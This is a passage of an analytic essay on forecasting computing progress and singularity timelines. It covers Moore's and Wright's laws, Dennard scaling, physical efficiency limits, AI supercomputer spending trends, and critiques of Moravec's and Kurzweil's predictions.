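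Moore's law and Wright's law are likely to diverge over many decades, because production cannot grow exponentially forever. If yearly output levels off, each doubling of cumulative production takes twice as long as the one before. Under Wright's law the fall in cost then slows too, whereas under Moore's law it continues at the same rate. For a time in the 1970s, according to Moore, the chip industry made more transistors each year than in all previous years combined, but by 2006 the growth of output had slowed.

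Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at present growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. A constant-rate forecast puts solar electricity at about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, whereas Wright's law gives $12 to $15 under plausible deployment scenarios. They consider the choice between the two methods an open question. Nagy and colleagues suspect that constant-rate forecasts do significantly worse over long horizons, where the error could go in either direction. Long-term studies of information technology have found growth faster than exponential, which a constant rate would have underestimated. Farmer and Lafond take those studies to suggest that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only over spans of 50 years or less.

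### When the trend itself changes

The errors in the worked example are small only if the drift and the size of the shocks stay the same throughout the forecast. Farmer and Lafond point out that some of their records contain clear breaks in trend, so the measured errors already include the effect of those breaks. In their data, breaks were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts.

That is reassuring about the horizons they tested, but the main test stops at 20 years. They report that extending it to 73 years makes little difference. However, a forecast needs five changes to start, so only one of their records is long enough to test any horizon beyond 34 years. That record is the cost of milk in the United States, which fell about 2 percent a year. The transistor record allows forecasts of up to 32 years, so the last two rows of the table, for 40 and 80 years, have no direct test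 in computing.

A slow change in the rate of progress would be hard to detect in tests of this length. Suppose the drift in the worked example wanders at random by about one percentage point a year. The typical error in a date forecast ten years ahead then rises only from 2.0 to 2.1 years, too little to notice in noisy data. For a date 80 years ahead, it rises from about 9 to about 15 years, not counting the extra error from having to estimate a changing rate.

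A sudden break in the trend can cause a larger error. If the doubling time goes from two years to four halfway through a forty-year forecast, the target arrives twenty years late, about four times the typical error in the table. For a forecast of several decades, this risk matters more than the year-to-year noise that the formula describes. The formula also doesn't give the probability of a break, because it assumes the process persists.

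In the one recent test, market data did not help predict technological advances. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied about 1.74 million product records for electronic components. The best available performance tended to improve in short jumps. Among 29 capabilities they examined closely, 78 percent of episodes of substantial advance lasted a single year. When they tried to forecast the next advance in 204 capabilities, adding twenty indicators of product mix, competition between manufacturers and changes in the market did not improve on forecasts based only on the history of the best performance. They were forecasting individual advances, not the end of a long trend, so other evidence might still reveal a coming break in the trend.

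Breaking a trend into its parts seems more promising. Baumgärtner and Farmer did this for wind power. The cost of turbines has fallen about 4 percent a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total, so the total falls more and more slowly. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind electricity to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually to level off near $35, which extending the past trend in total cost would not predict.

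The wind forecast hasn't been tested yet, and it could fail if installation gets cheaper. But the reasoning is the same as Moore's in 1975, when he separated the contributions of chip area, line width and cleverness and saw that one of them was nearly exhausted. He couldn't have seen this from the component counts alone, which had doubled every year for sixteen years.

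## What has kept computing power growing, and what could stop it?

In 1975 Moore split the growth in component counts into its sources and asked how much more growth each could provide. The same method works for the decades since. For most of that time the main source was smaller transistors. To fit twice as many into the same area of silicon, engineers have to cut each transistor's length and width to about 71 percent of their former size, which halves its area.

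Few technologies can improve this way. A car, for example, has to be big enough to carry people. But a chip consists of enormous numbers of nearly identical parts that switch signals, and a small part can do that as well as a large one.

### Dennard scaling

Shrinking transistors would have been much less useful if it had made chips overheat. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his team at IBM worked out how to avoid this, by reducing a transistor's voltage along with its dimensions. The power that a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

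C × V² × f,

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the number of switches per second. Suppose engineers divide the voltage and every dimension by s. Then C falls to 1/s of its old value and V² to 1/s², while f can rise by a factor of s because there is less charge to move. The power per transistor falls to 1/s². The area per transistor also falls to 1/s², so the power per unit of area, and therefore the heat, stays the same. With s = 1.4, a chip of the same size gets twice as many transistors, each switching 1.4 times as fast, and runs no hotter.

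This method, known as Dennard scaling, stopped working in the mid-2000s because the voltage could not keep falling. Even an ideal transistor at room temperature needs about 60 millivolts to change its current tenfold, so at very low voltages it barely switches off and current leaks through. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the voltage of present-day chips at roughly 0.7 volts and cites an argument that practical chips need at least 0.5. (CMOS is the standard way of building chips from transistors.) If the voltage stays fixed while everything else scales as before, the heat per unit of area doubles with each generation.

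In response, manufacturers stopped raising clock speeds, the rate at which a processor steps through its work. Clock speeds had risen from about 5 megahertz in 1981 to 2 gigahertz in 2000, and they levelled off at around 3.5 gigahertz. Energy efficiency also began to improve more slowly. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 but only every 2.7 years afterwards. Over twenty years, the earlier rate gives a 10,000-fold gain and the later rate a 170-fold gain. Transistor counts, which Moore's Law describes, did not reflect these changes and kept growing at the old rate for at least another decade.

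Leakage was less of a problem than the industry had feared. It had grown from about 0.01 percent of switching power in chips with one-micrometre features to about 10 percent in chips with features a tenth of that size. Extrapolating from this growth, industry forecasters in the early 2000s expected leakage to become the main use of power by the end of the decade, but it didn't. Manufacturers later adopted the FinFET, a transistor that leaks far less because its gate surrounds a raised fin on three sides.

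### Parallel and specialised chips

With clock speeds stuck, manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. More cores help only if a program can divide its work among them. If a fraction p of the work has to run in sequence, n cores speed it up by a factor of

1 / (p + (1 − p)/n).

This is Amdahl's law. With p = 0.1, sixteen cores make the program 6.4 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. In practice parallel chips did better than this suggests, because people used them on larger problems. The part of the work that can run in parallel often grows with the amount of data, while the sequential part hardly grows. Training a neural network suits parallel chips especially well because it is largely multiplying big grids of numbers.

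AI chips specialise in this kind of arithmetic. They share control circuits among many arithmetic units and use less precise numbers. The energy needed for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so a 4-bit multiplication takes about a sixteenth as much as a 16-bit one. Between 2019 and 2025, AI training moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025), so there are not many bits left to remove.

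Savings from specialisation also end once there is no waste left to remove, like those from the "cleverness" that Moore identified in 1975. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, has about ten times as many transistors for each 16-bit operation as a bare multiplying circuit would need. A chip that did nothing but multiply might recover most of that tenfold difference, but it would be useless for anything else.

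### Was the trend self-fulfilling?

A common explanation for the steadiness of Moore's Law is that the industry adopted it as a target, and this is partly right. A new generation of chips needs new machines for printing circuits, new materials and new design software, which different companies make. A supplier that is ready two years early has nobody to sell to, and one that is late delays everybody else. The industry therefore published roadmaps that set out what each generation would require and when. This shared timetable made it safer for each company to invest and probably made progress more regular.

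But agreeing on a timetable does not make it feasible. If carmakers agreed to double fuel economy every two years, a 25-mile-per-gallon car would have to reach 1,600 miles per gallon in twelve years, which no amount of coordination could achieve. Chipmakers had to stop raising clock speeds despite strong commercial reasons to continue. Computing was also improving quickly before the industry had a target. The energy efficiency of computers rose at a similar rate in the days of vacuum tubes, before Moore had published his prediction.

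The roadmaps now project slower progress. According to Ho and colleagues, the 2022 edition of the industry's main roadmap projected that the gate pitch, the distance between the gates of neighbouring transistors, would shrink from 48 nanometres to only 38 by 2037. Even if everything else on the chip shrank in proportion, density would rise just 1.6-fold in fifteen years. The committee could not have sped up progress just by setting a smaller target.

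### The effort behind each doubling

However, a target can persuade companies to spend more as progress gets harder, and spending did rise greatly. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

In the working-paper version of their study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated research effort from spending instead of counting researchers directly. They added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree to get the number of skilled people the money could have hired. They assumed that transistor counts kept doubling every two years. Because they held growth constant, research productivity, meaning growth per researcher, fell by exactly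 as much as research effort rose. From 1971 to 2014, productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8 percent a year. At that rate, the effort needed to double transistor counts doubles about every ten years.

The size of the increase depends on whose research is counted. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each company's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, they found an 8-fold rise. A broader measure showed a 26-fold rise. Counting Intel alone gave a 347-fold rise, but Intel had only 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971. If the records miss some early companies that later disappeared, all these figures are too high, but the gap would have to be very large to erase even the 8-fold rise.

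Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to treating exponential growth as normal. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added far more transistors than the early ones did, and it is hardly surprising that it took more people. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but it doesn't affect an extrapolation of Moore's Law, which predicts further doublings, because somebody has to pay for each one.

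If the effort per doubling kept rising at the same rate, keeping the pace for forty years after 2014 would take about 15 times the 2014 effort, and keeping it for eighty years would take about 220 times. Bloom and colleagues find that total research effort in the United States has grown by 4.3 percent a year since the 1930s. An industry whose effort grows at 6.8 percent a year would double its share of all research about every 28 years, which can continue for a long time but not indefinitely. This comparison is inexact because the 4.3 percent covers only the United States, while the chip companies come from all over the world. Bloom and colleagues also suggest that productivity in chip research may have fallen so fast because effort rose so fast and used up the easier ideas sooner. In that case, lower spending would slow progress without ending it.

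### Physical limits

Transistors cannot shrink below the size of a few atoms. Process names such as "2 nanometre" suggest that transistors are close to this limit, but the names no longer describe any actual dimension. On the H100, each transistor takes up an average of about 10,000 square nanometres, the area of a square 100 nanometres on a side. Ho and colleagues cite estimates for the smallest possible gate that range from 0.5 nanometres, roughly the repeating distance in a silicon crystal, to 3 nanometres. A whole transistor is about five times as wide as its gate. If manufacturers could pack such transistors edge to edge, density would rise by a factor of 44 to 1,600, or five to eleven doublings. Stacking transistors in layers would allow more, but manufacturers would have to remove the heat from every layer.

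Heat also has a theoretical minimum. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least

kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Before the erasure the bit could be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one, so its entropy falls by k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least that much entropy, which takes kT ln 2 of heat. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Switching a gate in a modern chip takes at least 10⁻¹⁶ joules, about 35,000 times as much.

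Conventional chips can't get close to the bound, so they can't achieve all fifteen of the further efficiency doublings it seems to allow. Random thermal motion would soon corrupt a bit held by so little energy, and reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times more. Chips also use much of their energy to charge the wires between transistors. The capacitance of a centimetre of wire hardly changed between 2007 and 2022, even as transistors shrank.

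Ho and colleagues combined these costs in a simple model:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V².

Here Q is the energy needed to switch a transistor, and N is the number of transistors that switch in each operation, with about one wire charged per transistor. C is now the capacitance per unit length of wire, L is the average wire length, and V is the voltage. They gave each quantity a range, such as 30 to 3,000 for N and 0.1 to 0.6 volts for V, and repeatedly drew random values from those ranges. Their central estimate for the best possible chip is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, which is about 207 times the efficiency of the H100 after adjusting for precision.

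A 207-fold improvement is 7.7 doublings. At 2.7 years per doubling, conventional chips would reach the limit about 21 years after 2023, in the mid-2040s. The standard deviation of the estimate is a factor of five in either direction, which moves the date to about 2037 or 2050. These dates assume that efficiency keeps improving at its recent rate. If progress slows, as seems more likely, chips will reach the limit later.

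The estimate leaves out computers that work on different principles. Reversible computers, for instance, would avoid erasing bits and recover most of the energy that ordinary chips lose as heat. If Kurzweil is right that a new technology replaces each exhausted one, computing power could keep growing past limits of this kind, but his claim needs its own evidence.

An efficiency limit also caps how much computation a dollar can buy. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. Even if the chip became free, the buyer would still pay for electricity, so computation per dollar could rise only about 11-fold without better efficiency. The 207-fold gain in efficiency would raise that to roughly 2,300-fold, or eleven doublings, if electricity prices stay the same.

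This weakens one attraction of the four-premise argument, which is that it tolerates large errors in the estimate of how much computation a mind requires. Conventional chips might just reach a thousand times the computation per dollar of 2023 chips, but a millionfold increase would depend on a technology that nobody has yet built at scale.

### Chips in 2026

Chip density is already growing much more slowly than it used to. TSMC (2025), the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, announced that its A14 process, due in 2028, would fit over 20 percent more logic into the same area than N2, which was about to enter volume production. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) puts the gain at 23 percent. TSMC (2026) also announced A13, which is due in 2029 and takes up 6 percent less area than A14. Together the two steps raise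 logic density by about 30 percent in four years, whereas doubling every two years would have raised it fourfold. At TSMC's planned rate, a doubling takes about ten years.

TSMC has a separate line of processes for AI chips, but the next step in that line is no larger. A16 offers 7 to 10 percent more density than the version of N2 it builds on, and TSMC now expects volume production in 2027. A16's successor, A12, should bring a bigger improvement in 2029, though TSMC has not published figures.

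Manufacturers can also raise the number of components by using more silicon. TSMC already combines several chips in packages that cover 5.5 times the largest area its printing machines can expose at once. It plans packages of 14 times that area for 2028, with about ten large processors and 20 stacks of memory. That would be a 2.5-fold increase in two years, faster than Moore's Law. But the buyer pays for the extra silicon, and a bigger package does not make transistors cheaper.

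Transistors may have become more expensive. Live in the Future, a website that compiled estimates of wafer prices and transistor densities, puts the cost of a billion transistors at $11.30 in 2004, $2.77 in 2011 and $0.97 in 2022. The cost halved about every three and a half years until 2011, and about every seven years from then until 2022. It then rose by 22 percent, to $1.18, with the 2-nanometre generation in 2025. These figures are unofficial, and the price of a new process can fall later, so the rise is less certain than the slowdown before it. Shilov, in *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers*, reports a rumour that A16 wafers will cost 50 percent more than those of the previous generation. If the rumour is right, each transistor would cost at least 36 percent more, because density increases by at most 10 percent. Data-centre operators might still buy the chips, because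 A16 cuts power use by 15 to 20 percent at the same speed.

### Better hardware and higher spending

By contrast, AI supercomputers seem to have become faster mostly because their owners bought more hardware. Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 of them and measured trends among the 57 that ranked in the world's top ten when they began operating between 2019 and early 2025. Performance grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, while the cost of the hardware grew 1.9-fold a year after inflation and power use grew 2.0-fold.

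Dividing the 2.5-fold annual growth in performance by the 1.9-fold growth in cost shows that performance per dollar grew about 1.3-fold a year, doubling every two and a half years. This is the figure to compare with the computing trend, and it is a little slower than the traditional doubling every two years. The estimate is rough, since taking opposite ends of the 90 percent ranges for performance and cost gives doubling times from 1.7 to 5 years. The leading machine of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 57 times the performance of Summit, the leader in 2019, but cost 35 times as much, so it was only about 1.6 times better per dollar. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Colossus because Summit was a government machine, and public buyers often get discounts.

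Performance per watt grew 1.34-fold a year, mostly because of better chips. At that rate, the 207-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues estimate would take about 18 years instead of 21. The data end before 2-nanometre chips reached the market, so they cannot show whether more expensive transistors will slow growth in performance per dollar.

Shortages can also slow the growth of computing power. Each large AI processor needs several stacks of high-speed memory, so if memory makers cannot keep up, complete systems become more expensive without computing any faster. High prices encourage new factories, so a memory shortage may only interrupt the trend. Electricity is likely to be a more lasting constraint. If the trends to 2025 continued, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would use two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. In early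 2025 nobody had publicly reported a data-centre campus larger than one gigawatt. Pilz and colleagues expect power to become the main bottleneck, and companies to respond by spreading training across several sites. That would get around the limits of local grids but use about as much electricity in total.

Spending cannot outgrow the economy for long. At 1.9-fold growth a year, the cost of a single machine would rise from $200 billion in 2030 to $5 trillion in 2035 and more than $100 trillion in 2040, about as much as the whole world now produces in a year. Investors would presumably stop long before then. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which investment pays for better AI, better AI attracts users, and the users attract more investment. This cycle can continue only while revenue justifies building the next machine.

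Once spending reaches the largest share of the economy that investors will accept, it can grow only as fast as the economy does. The table assumes the economy grows 3 percent a year.

| | Growth of the leading machine | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Spending and hardware both grow as in 2019–2025 | 2.5-fold a year | 9 months |
| Spending grows with the economy, hardware improves as before | 1.35-fold a year | 2.3 years |
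| Spending grows with the economy, hardware stops improving | 1.03-fold a year | 23 years |

Higher spending can still get someone a machine of a given size sooner. On a fixed budget, computing power would grow 1.3-fold a year and take about 25 years to reach a thousand times that of Colossus. If spending rose fast enough to sustain 2.5-fold growth, it would take only seven and a half years, but the machine would cost nearly $900 billion. Another thousandfold increase at the same rate would cost more than $100 trillion, so most of it would have to come from better hardware.

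## What must be added to computing power to predict a singularity?

A forecast of computing power predicts when a given budget will buy a given amount of computation. To predict when machines will reach human level, a forecaster must also estimate how much computation a human brain does, choose the price at which such a machine would matter, and explain where its software will come from. To date a singularity, the forecaster must also decide how far beyond human level the rupture in history lies. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil both published enough of their reasoning for readers to check these added assumptions.

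### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina does some processing of its own, picking out edges and movement at about a million points in the image roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection of this kind, so matching the retina would take

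1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). Moravec put the brain at about 100,000 times the size of the retina. Multiplying by that gave 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

This calculation makes the big assumption that all nerve tissue does the same amount of work per unit of volume. Moravec checked the result against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each one. At chess, then, Deep Blue matched an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, but nobody had measured this, and a tenth or a thousandth might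 have seemed just as plausible.

Moravec had also revised his estimate. His first estimate, written up in 1974 and based on counting switching operations in the brain, was about 10¹² operations per second, a hundredth of the later figure, according to *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

Moravec chose a price of $1,000. The biggest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his target, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he saw no point in using one to imitate a single person when real people were plentiful. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. He forecast that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

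The table shows how much this date depends on the inputs. Moravec reported that a typical AI program had about 500 MIPS available in 1998. If that was roughly what $1,000 bought, his target was 17.6 doublings away.

| Doubling time | Brain needs 10¹² per second (1974 estimate) | Brain needs 10¹⁴ (1998 estimate) | Brain needs 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2009 | 2016 | 2026 |
| 18 months | 2014 | 2024 | 2039 |
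| 2 years | 2020 | 2033 | 2053 |
| 4 years | 2042 | 2068 | 2108 |

At a two-year doubling time, a thousandfold increase in the estimate of the brain's computing power adds only 20 years to the wait for computers to match it, whereas halving the growth rate doubles the wait, adding 35 years. The two errors compound, so if the brain needs 10¹⁷ operations per second, the same slowdown adds 55 years.

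### How Kurzweil gets 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second and acknowledged that some estimates were a hundred times lower. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010 and that much computing power to cost $1,000 by 2020.

The later date of 2029 allows time to develop the software, which Kurzweil planned to get from the brain. The resolution of brain scanning was doubling roughly every year, and researchers already had models of a couple of dozen brain regions. He thought it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. Engineers would then use the brain's methods to build machines that matched human intelligence by the end of that decade. He bet that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation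 alone.

Getting to 2045 takes a separate calculation. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), from a project that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs it from his book:

1. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second. (This is 10¹⁶ each for ten billion people.)
2. By the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world spends $10¹² a year on computing. Each year's new hardware therefore adds 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶, as much as all human brains.
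3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶. The same spending adds 10³⁵ a year, a billion times as much as all human brains.

Kurzweil placed the singularity at the point where computing power is a billion times that of all human brains, because he judged that merely matching them would not change human capability profoundly enough. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the events of the early 2030s would not already be disruptive enough. The billionfold level might make sense as an upper bound, a point by which something drastic should have happened, but an upper bound is a weaker claim than a predicted date.

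The curve of computing power does nothing special in 2045, the year Kurzweil (2005) gives for the singularity. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he accepts that growth rates "will still be finite" and says only that change will be extreme enough to look like a rupture in history, at least to people who have not enhanced their minds. He defines the singularity by the pace of technical progress, which becomes too fast for unenhanced people to follow, but he dates it by the amount of hardware produced in a year. To connect the two, he would need to show how much each increase in hardware speeds up progress.

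The level has changed more than the date. The New Republic's *The Prophet* quotes the sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, as predicting that people will extend their minds "many millions-fold by 2045". The earlier book's figure is for a not quite identical quantity, so the two do not contradict each other. But if the date came from a trend crossing a fixed level, a much lower level should have produced an earlier date.

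Kurzweil's date of 2045 also depends on the doubling time continuing to shrink, which he expects because of his law of accelerating returns. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 takes 30 doublings. If the starting point is 2032, he has 13 years for them, or about five months each. In the question-and-answer piece, he more optimistically expects $1,000 to buy a thousand brains' worth, or 10¹⁹, in 2030, but that still leaves 23 doublings in 15 years, or one every eight months. His figure for information technology in 2005 was a doubling about every year. At that pace, the 30 doublings would take until the early 2060s, and with a two-year doubling time they would take until the 2090s.

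### How the hardware forecasts turned out

Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. It cost about $30,000 in 2023, so $1,000 bought about 3 × 10¹³ operations per second, a third of Moravec's target. If computation per dollar keeps doubling every two and a half years, the recent rate for AI supercomputers, $1,000 will reach the target by about 2027. Moravec's hardware forecast therefore looks good, though the comparison overstates the chip's performance because he was counting general-purpose instructions, not the specialised arithmetic of an AI chip.

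Kurzweil was nearly right about supercomputers, since Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2011. He was much too optimistic about price. He expected $1,000 to buy that speed by 2020, but in 2023 it bought only about 1/300 as much. At the recent rate of improvement, $1,000 won't buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second until the early 2040s.

The level Kurzweil set for 2045, 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000, is much further away. Computation would have to become about three trillion times cheaper than it was in 2023, which would take 41 doublings in computation per dollar, or until the 2120s at the recent rate. Spending ten times as much on computing as Kurzweil assumed would save only about eight years. Physical limits are a more serious obstacle. Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional chips could eventually offer about 2,300 times as much computation per dollar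 as in 2023, which would still leave $1,000 of computing about a billion times short of the 2045 level.

Human-level machines could still arrive by 2029, because they might run on hardware that costs far more than $1,000. Moravec had not expected anyone to pay for that, because he was thinking of one machine doing one person's work. Companies now spend billions of dollars on a single AI supercomputer because the systems they train on it can serve millions of customers. His price threshold is therefore a poor guide to when such machines would begin to matter.

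### Does software keep up with hardware?

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power depends on an assumption about software. It allows about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, and he conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. His figure assumes that someone will work out how to write very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

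In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (October 2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that human-level software would take much longer than Kurzweil expected. They claimed that his timeline "absolutely" required a massive acceleration in the scientific understanding of the brain. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), they thought such software could come from understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch, and considered all three unlikely by 2045.

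Allen and Greaves doubted that brain science was speeding up exponentially, because its big discoveries, such as the brain's ability to rewire itself, had come at irregular intervals. They also described a "complexity brake", by which each advance reveals more that needs explaining. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their main example, that the more closely researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons. Copying a brain would not avoid the problem, because a scan shows how the parts are arranged but not how they behave, just as a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight. Allen and Greaves thought that research on building AI from scratch was a long way from success, was not improving exponentially, and would also run into the complexity brake.

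In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was parodying. Allen and Greaves had cited only an essay from 2001 and had not dealt with the book's arguments. The complaint was fair, since Kurzweil agrees in the book that hardware is necessary but not sufficient, and spends a chapter on the brain. He argues there that scanning resolution and the size of databases of brain measurements were both doubling about every year, and that working models soon followed the data.

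His best answer to the complexity brake, which Moravec had largely anticipated, is that a human genome holds only a few billion bits, far too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons one by one. The brain must therefore consist largely of repeated structures that experience then shapes, and much of the variation that neuroscientists see may result from learning. This is a good argument that the brain's basic design is compact, but the design could still be hard to discover, because even a short program can be very hard to reconstruct from its behaviour.

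The other half of Kurzweil's answer is incomplete, because understanding does not necessarily double every year when data do. AI Impacts points out that he never measured the pace of software in years or compared it with the pace of hardware. It similarly criticizes Allen and Greaves for describing progress as slow without measuring it. Neither side had a good way to tell how much neuroscience remained to be done.

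Developers mostly bypassed this dispute by building the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 without a detailed theory of the brain. These systems write software, hold long conversations and solve advanced mathematics problems. They are large neural networks, which borrow little more from neuroscience than the general idea of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Allen and Greaves had considered this approach, building from scratch, unpromising. Their claim that so much progress in brain science was "absolutely" necessary now looks wrong for a wide range of intellectual work. Slow progress in neuroscience is therefore no longer a strong reason to doubt that a singularity will arrive by 2045, but they may still be right that none will, since a system can be very good at mathematics and programming without matching people at everything.

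These results do not support Kurzweil's reasoning about software either. He expected the necessary methods to come from effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, but neuroscientists do not have such models. If a machine does match human intelligence by 2029, he will have predicted the date correctly, but partly for the wrong reason.

Moravec's account has held up better. He argued that AI performance improves as researchers get access to faster computers, and that the field stagnated from 1960 to 1990 because a typical AI program had only about 1 MIPS to run on, even as computers in general became far more powerful. Vision programs could follow a white line with about 1 MIPS and a road with 100 MIPS. He expected programs to acquire most of their content by learning from examples. Big computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those in individual robots, would process the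 training data under human supervision, and manufacturers would then copy the results into every robot. Apart from its focus on robots, this is a fair description of how companies now make AI systems. But researchers also needed better training methods and huge collections of text and images, which a graph of computing power doesn't show.

### How much is more computing worth?

Even with good software, a large increase in computing power may have only modest effects. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, argued this in a post for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, updated in January 2018. He estimated that computing power had improved about ten-billion-fold over several decades. This mattered a great deal, but its effects on society and the economy were gradual, and it did not transform human existence. People value health more than computation,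 for example. Each doubling of computing power helps researchers find drugs and evaluate treatments, but health improves far more slowly than computers do.

Felten's main example is chess. Players have Elo ratings, on a scale where a lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64 percent. The ratings of chess programs rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years while their computing power grew exponentially. Moravec's figures show the same pattern over an earlier period. Between 1956 and 1997, the best machines' ratings rose from about 800 to over 2,700, while the number of move sequences they could explore grew ten-million-fold, or about 23 doublings. Each doubling therefore came with a gain of roughly 80 points, partly because of better programming.

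Felten suggests that designing better machines may be like chess. If machine intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current level, then over time T it grows roughly as T × log T, barely faster than a straight line. He argues that anyone who predicts an explosion has to explain why growth would not follow this pattern, though he does not claim to know that it would.

Whether chess performance grew linearly or exponentially depends on whether ratings or odds are the better measure of skill. Elo ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is exponential growth in the odds. The gain of 1,900 points multiplied the odds by more than 50,000. This is still much less than ten million, so Felten is right that returns diminished.

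Steady improvement can also have sudden consequences. Chess programs gained rating points at much the same pace before and after 1997, but in that year a machine went from losing to the world champion to beating him. Similarly, in paid work, employers might have little use for a machine until it slightly surpassed human level, and then a great deal. Steady gains in skill could therefore change the economy abruptly, though Felten's argument is still a good reason not to assume that they will.

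So far, economic output has grown much more slowly than the computing power behind AI. The leading AI supercomputer of March 2025 was 57 times as powerful as the leader of 2019, while the world economy grew by less than a fifth over the same period. This fits Felten's argument, but it is weak evidence about future growth, because few businesses used AI for much of their work during most of those years and the pandemic also held down growth.

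Output can also lag even when AI clearly speeds up individual tasks, because Amdahl's law applies to organisations as well as to chips. If AI does 80 percent of a project instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the project finishes only five times as fast. The amount of code or text that AI produces is therefore a poor guide to its effect on finished products. The explosive growth of a singularity would require machines to take over nearly all of the slow steps, including the physical ones.

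### Kurzweil's record as a forecaster

Kurzweil defends his later dates partly by citing the accuracy of his earlier predictions. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) tested the predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They split these into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to grade them. Each volunteer worked through the list in a random order, so that nobody could choose the easy ones. The volunteers counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011, which gave Kurzweil two extra years.

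One volunteer graded all 172 statements and the others graded at least ten each, making 531 assessments. They rated the statement true in 27 percent of assessments, weakly true in 15 percent, weakly false in 14 percent and false in 32 percent, and could not classify it in 11 percent. Giving every volunteer equal weight changed the results by about one percentage point. A separate group of online volunteers was harsher, with 41 percent of ratings false and 16 percent weakly false, but that exercise was neither blinded nor randomised.

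Armstrong and colleagues consider a success rate of 42 percent impressive because many of the predictions were quite specific. One was that people would use idle computers on the internet to create virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their assessment is subjective, since it is hard to say in hindsight how surprising a prediction would have been in 1999. Nobody made a rival list at the time for comparison.

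Armstrong and colleagues are less impressed by Kurzweil's assessment of himself. One review that he commissioned rated 102 of his 108 predictions correct (94 percent), and another rated 127 of 147 correct (86 percent). The researchers conclude that his model of continuing exponential trends in computing deserves more attention than his personal judgement, because someone who scores himself so generously is probably not learning much from his mistakes.

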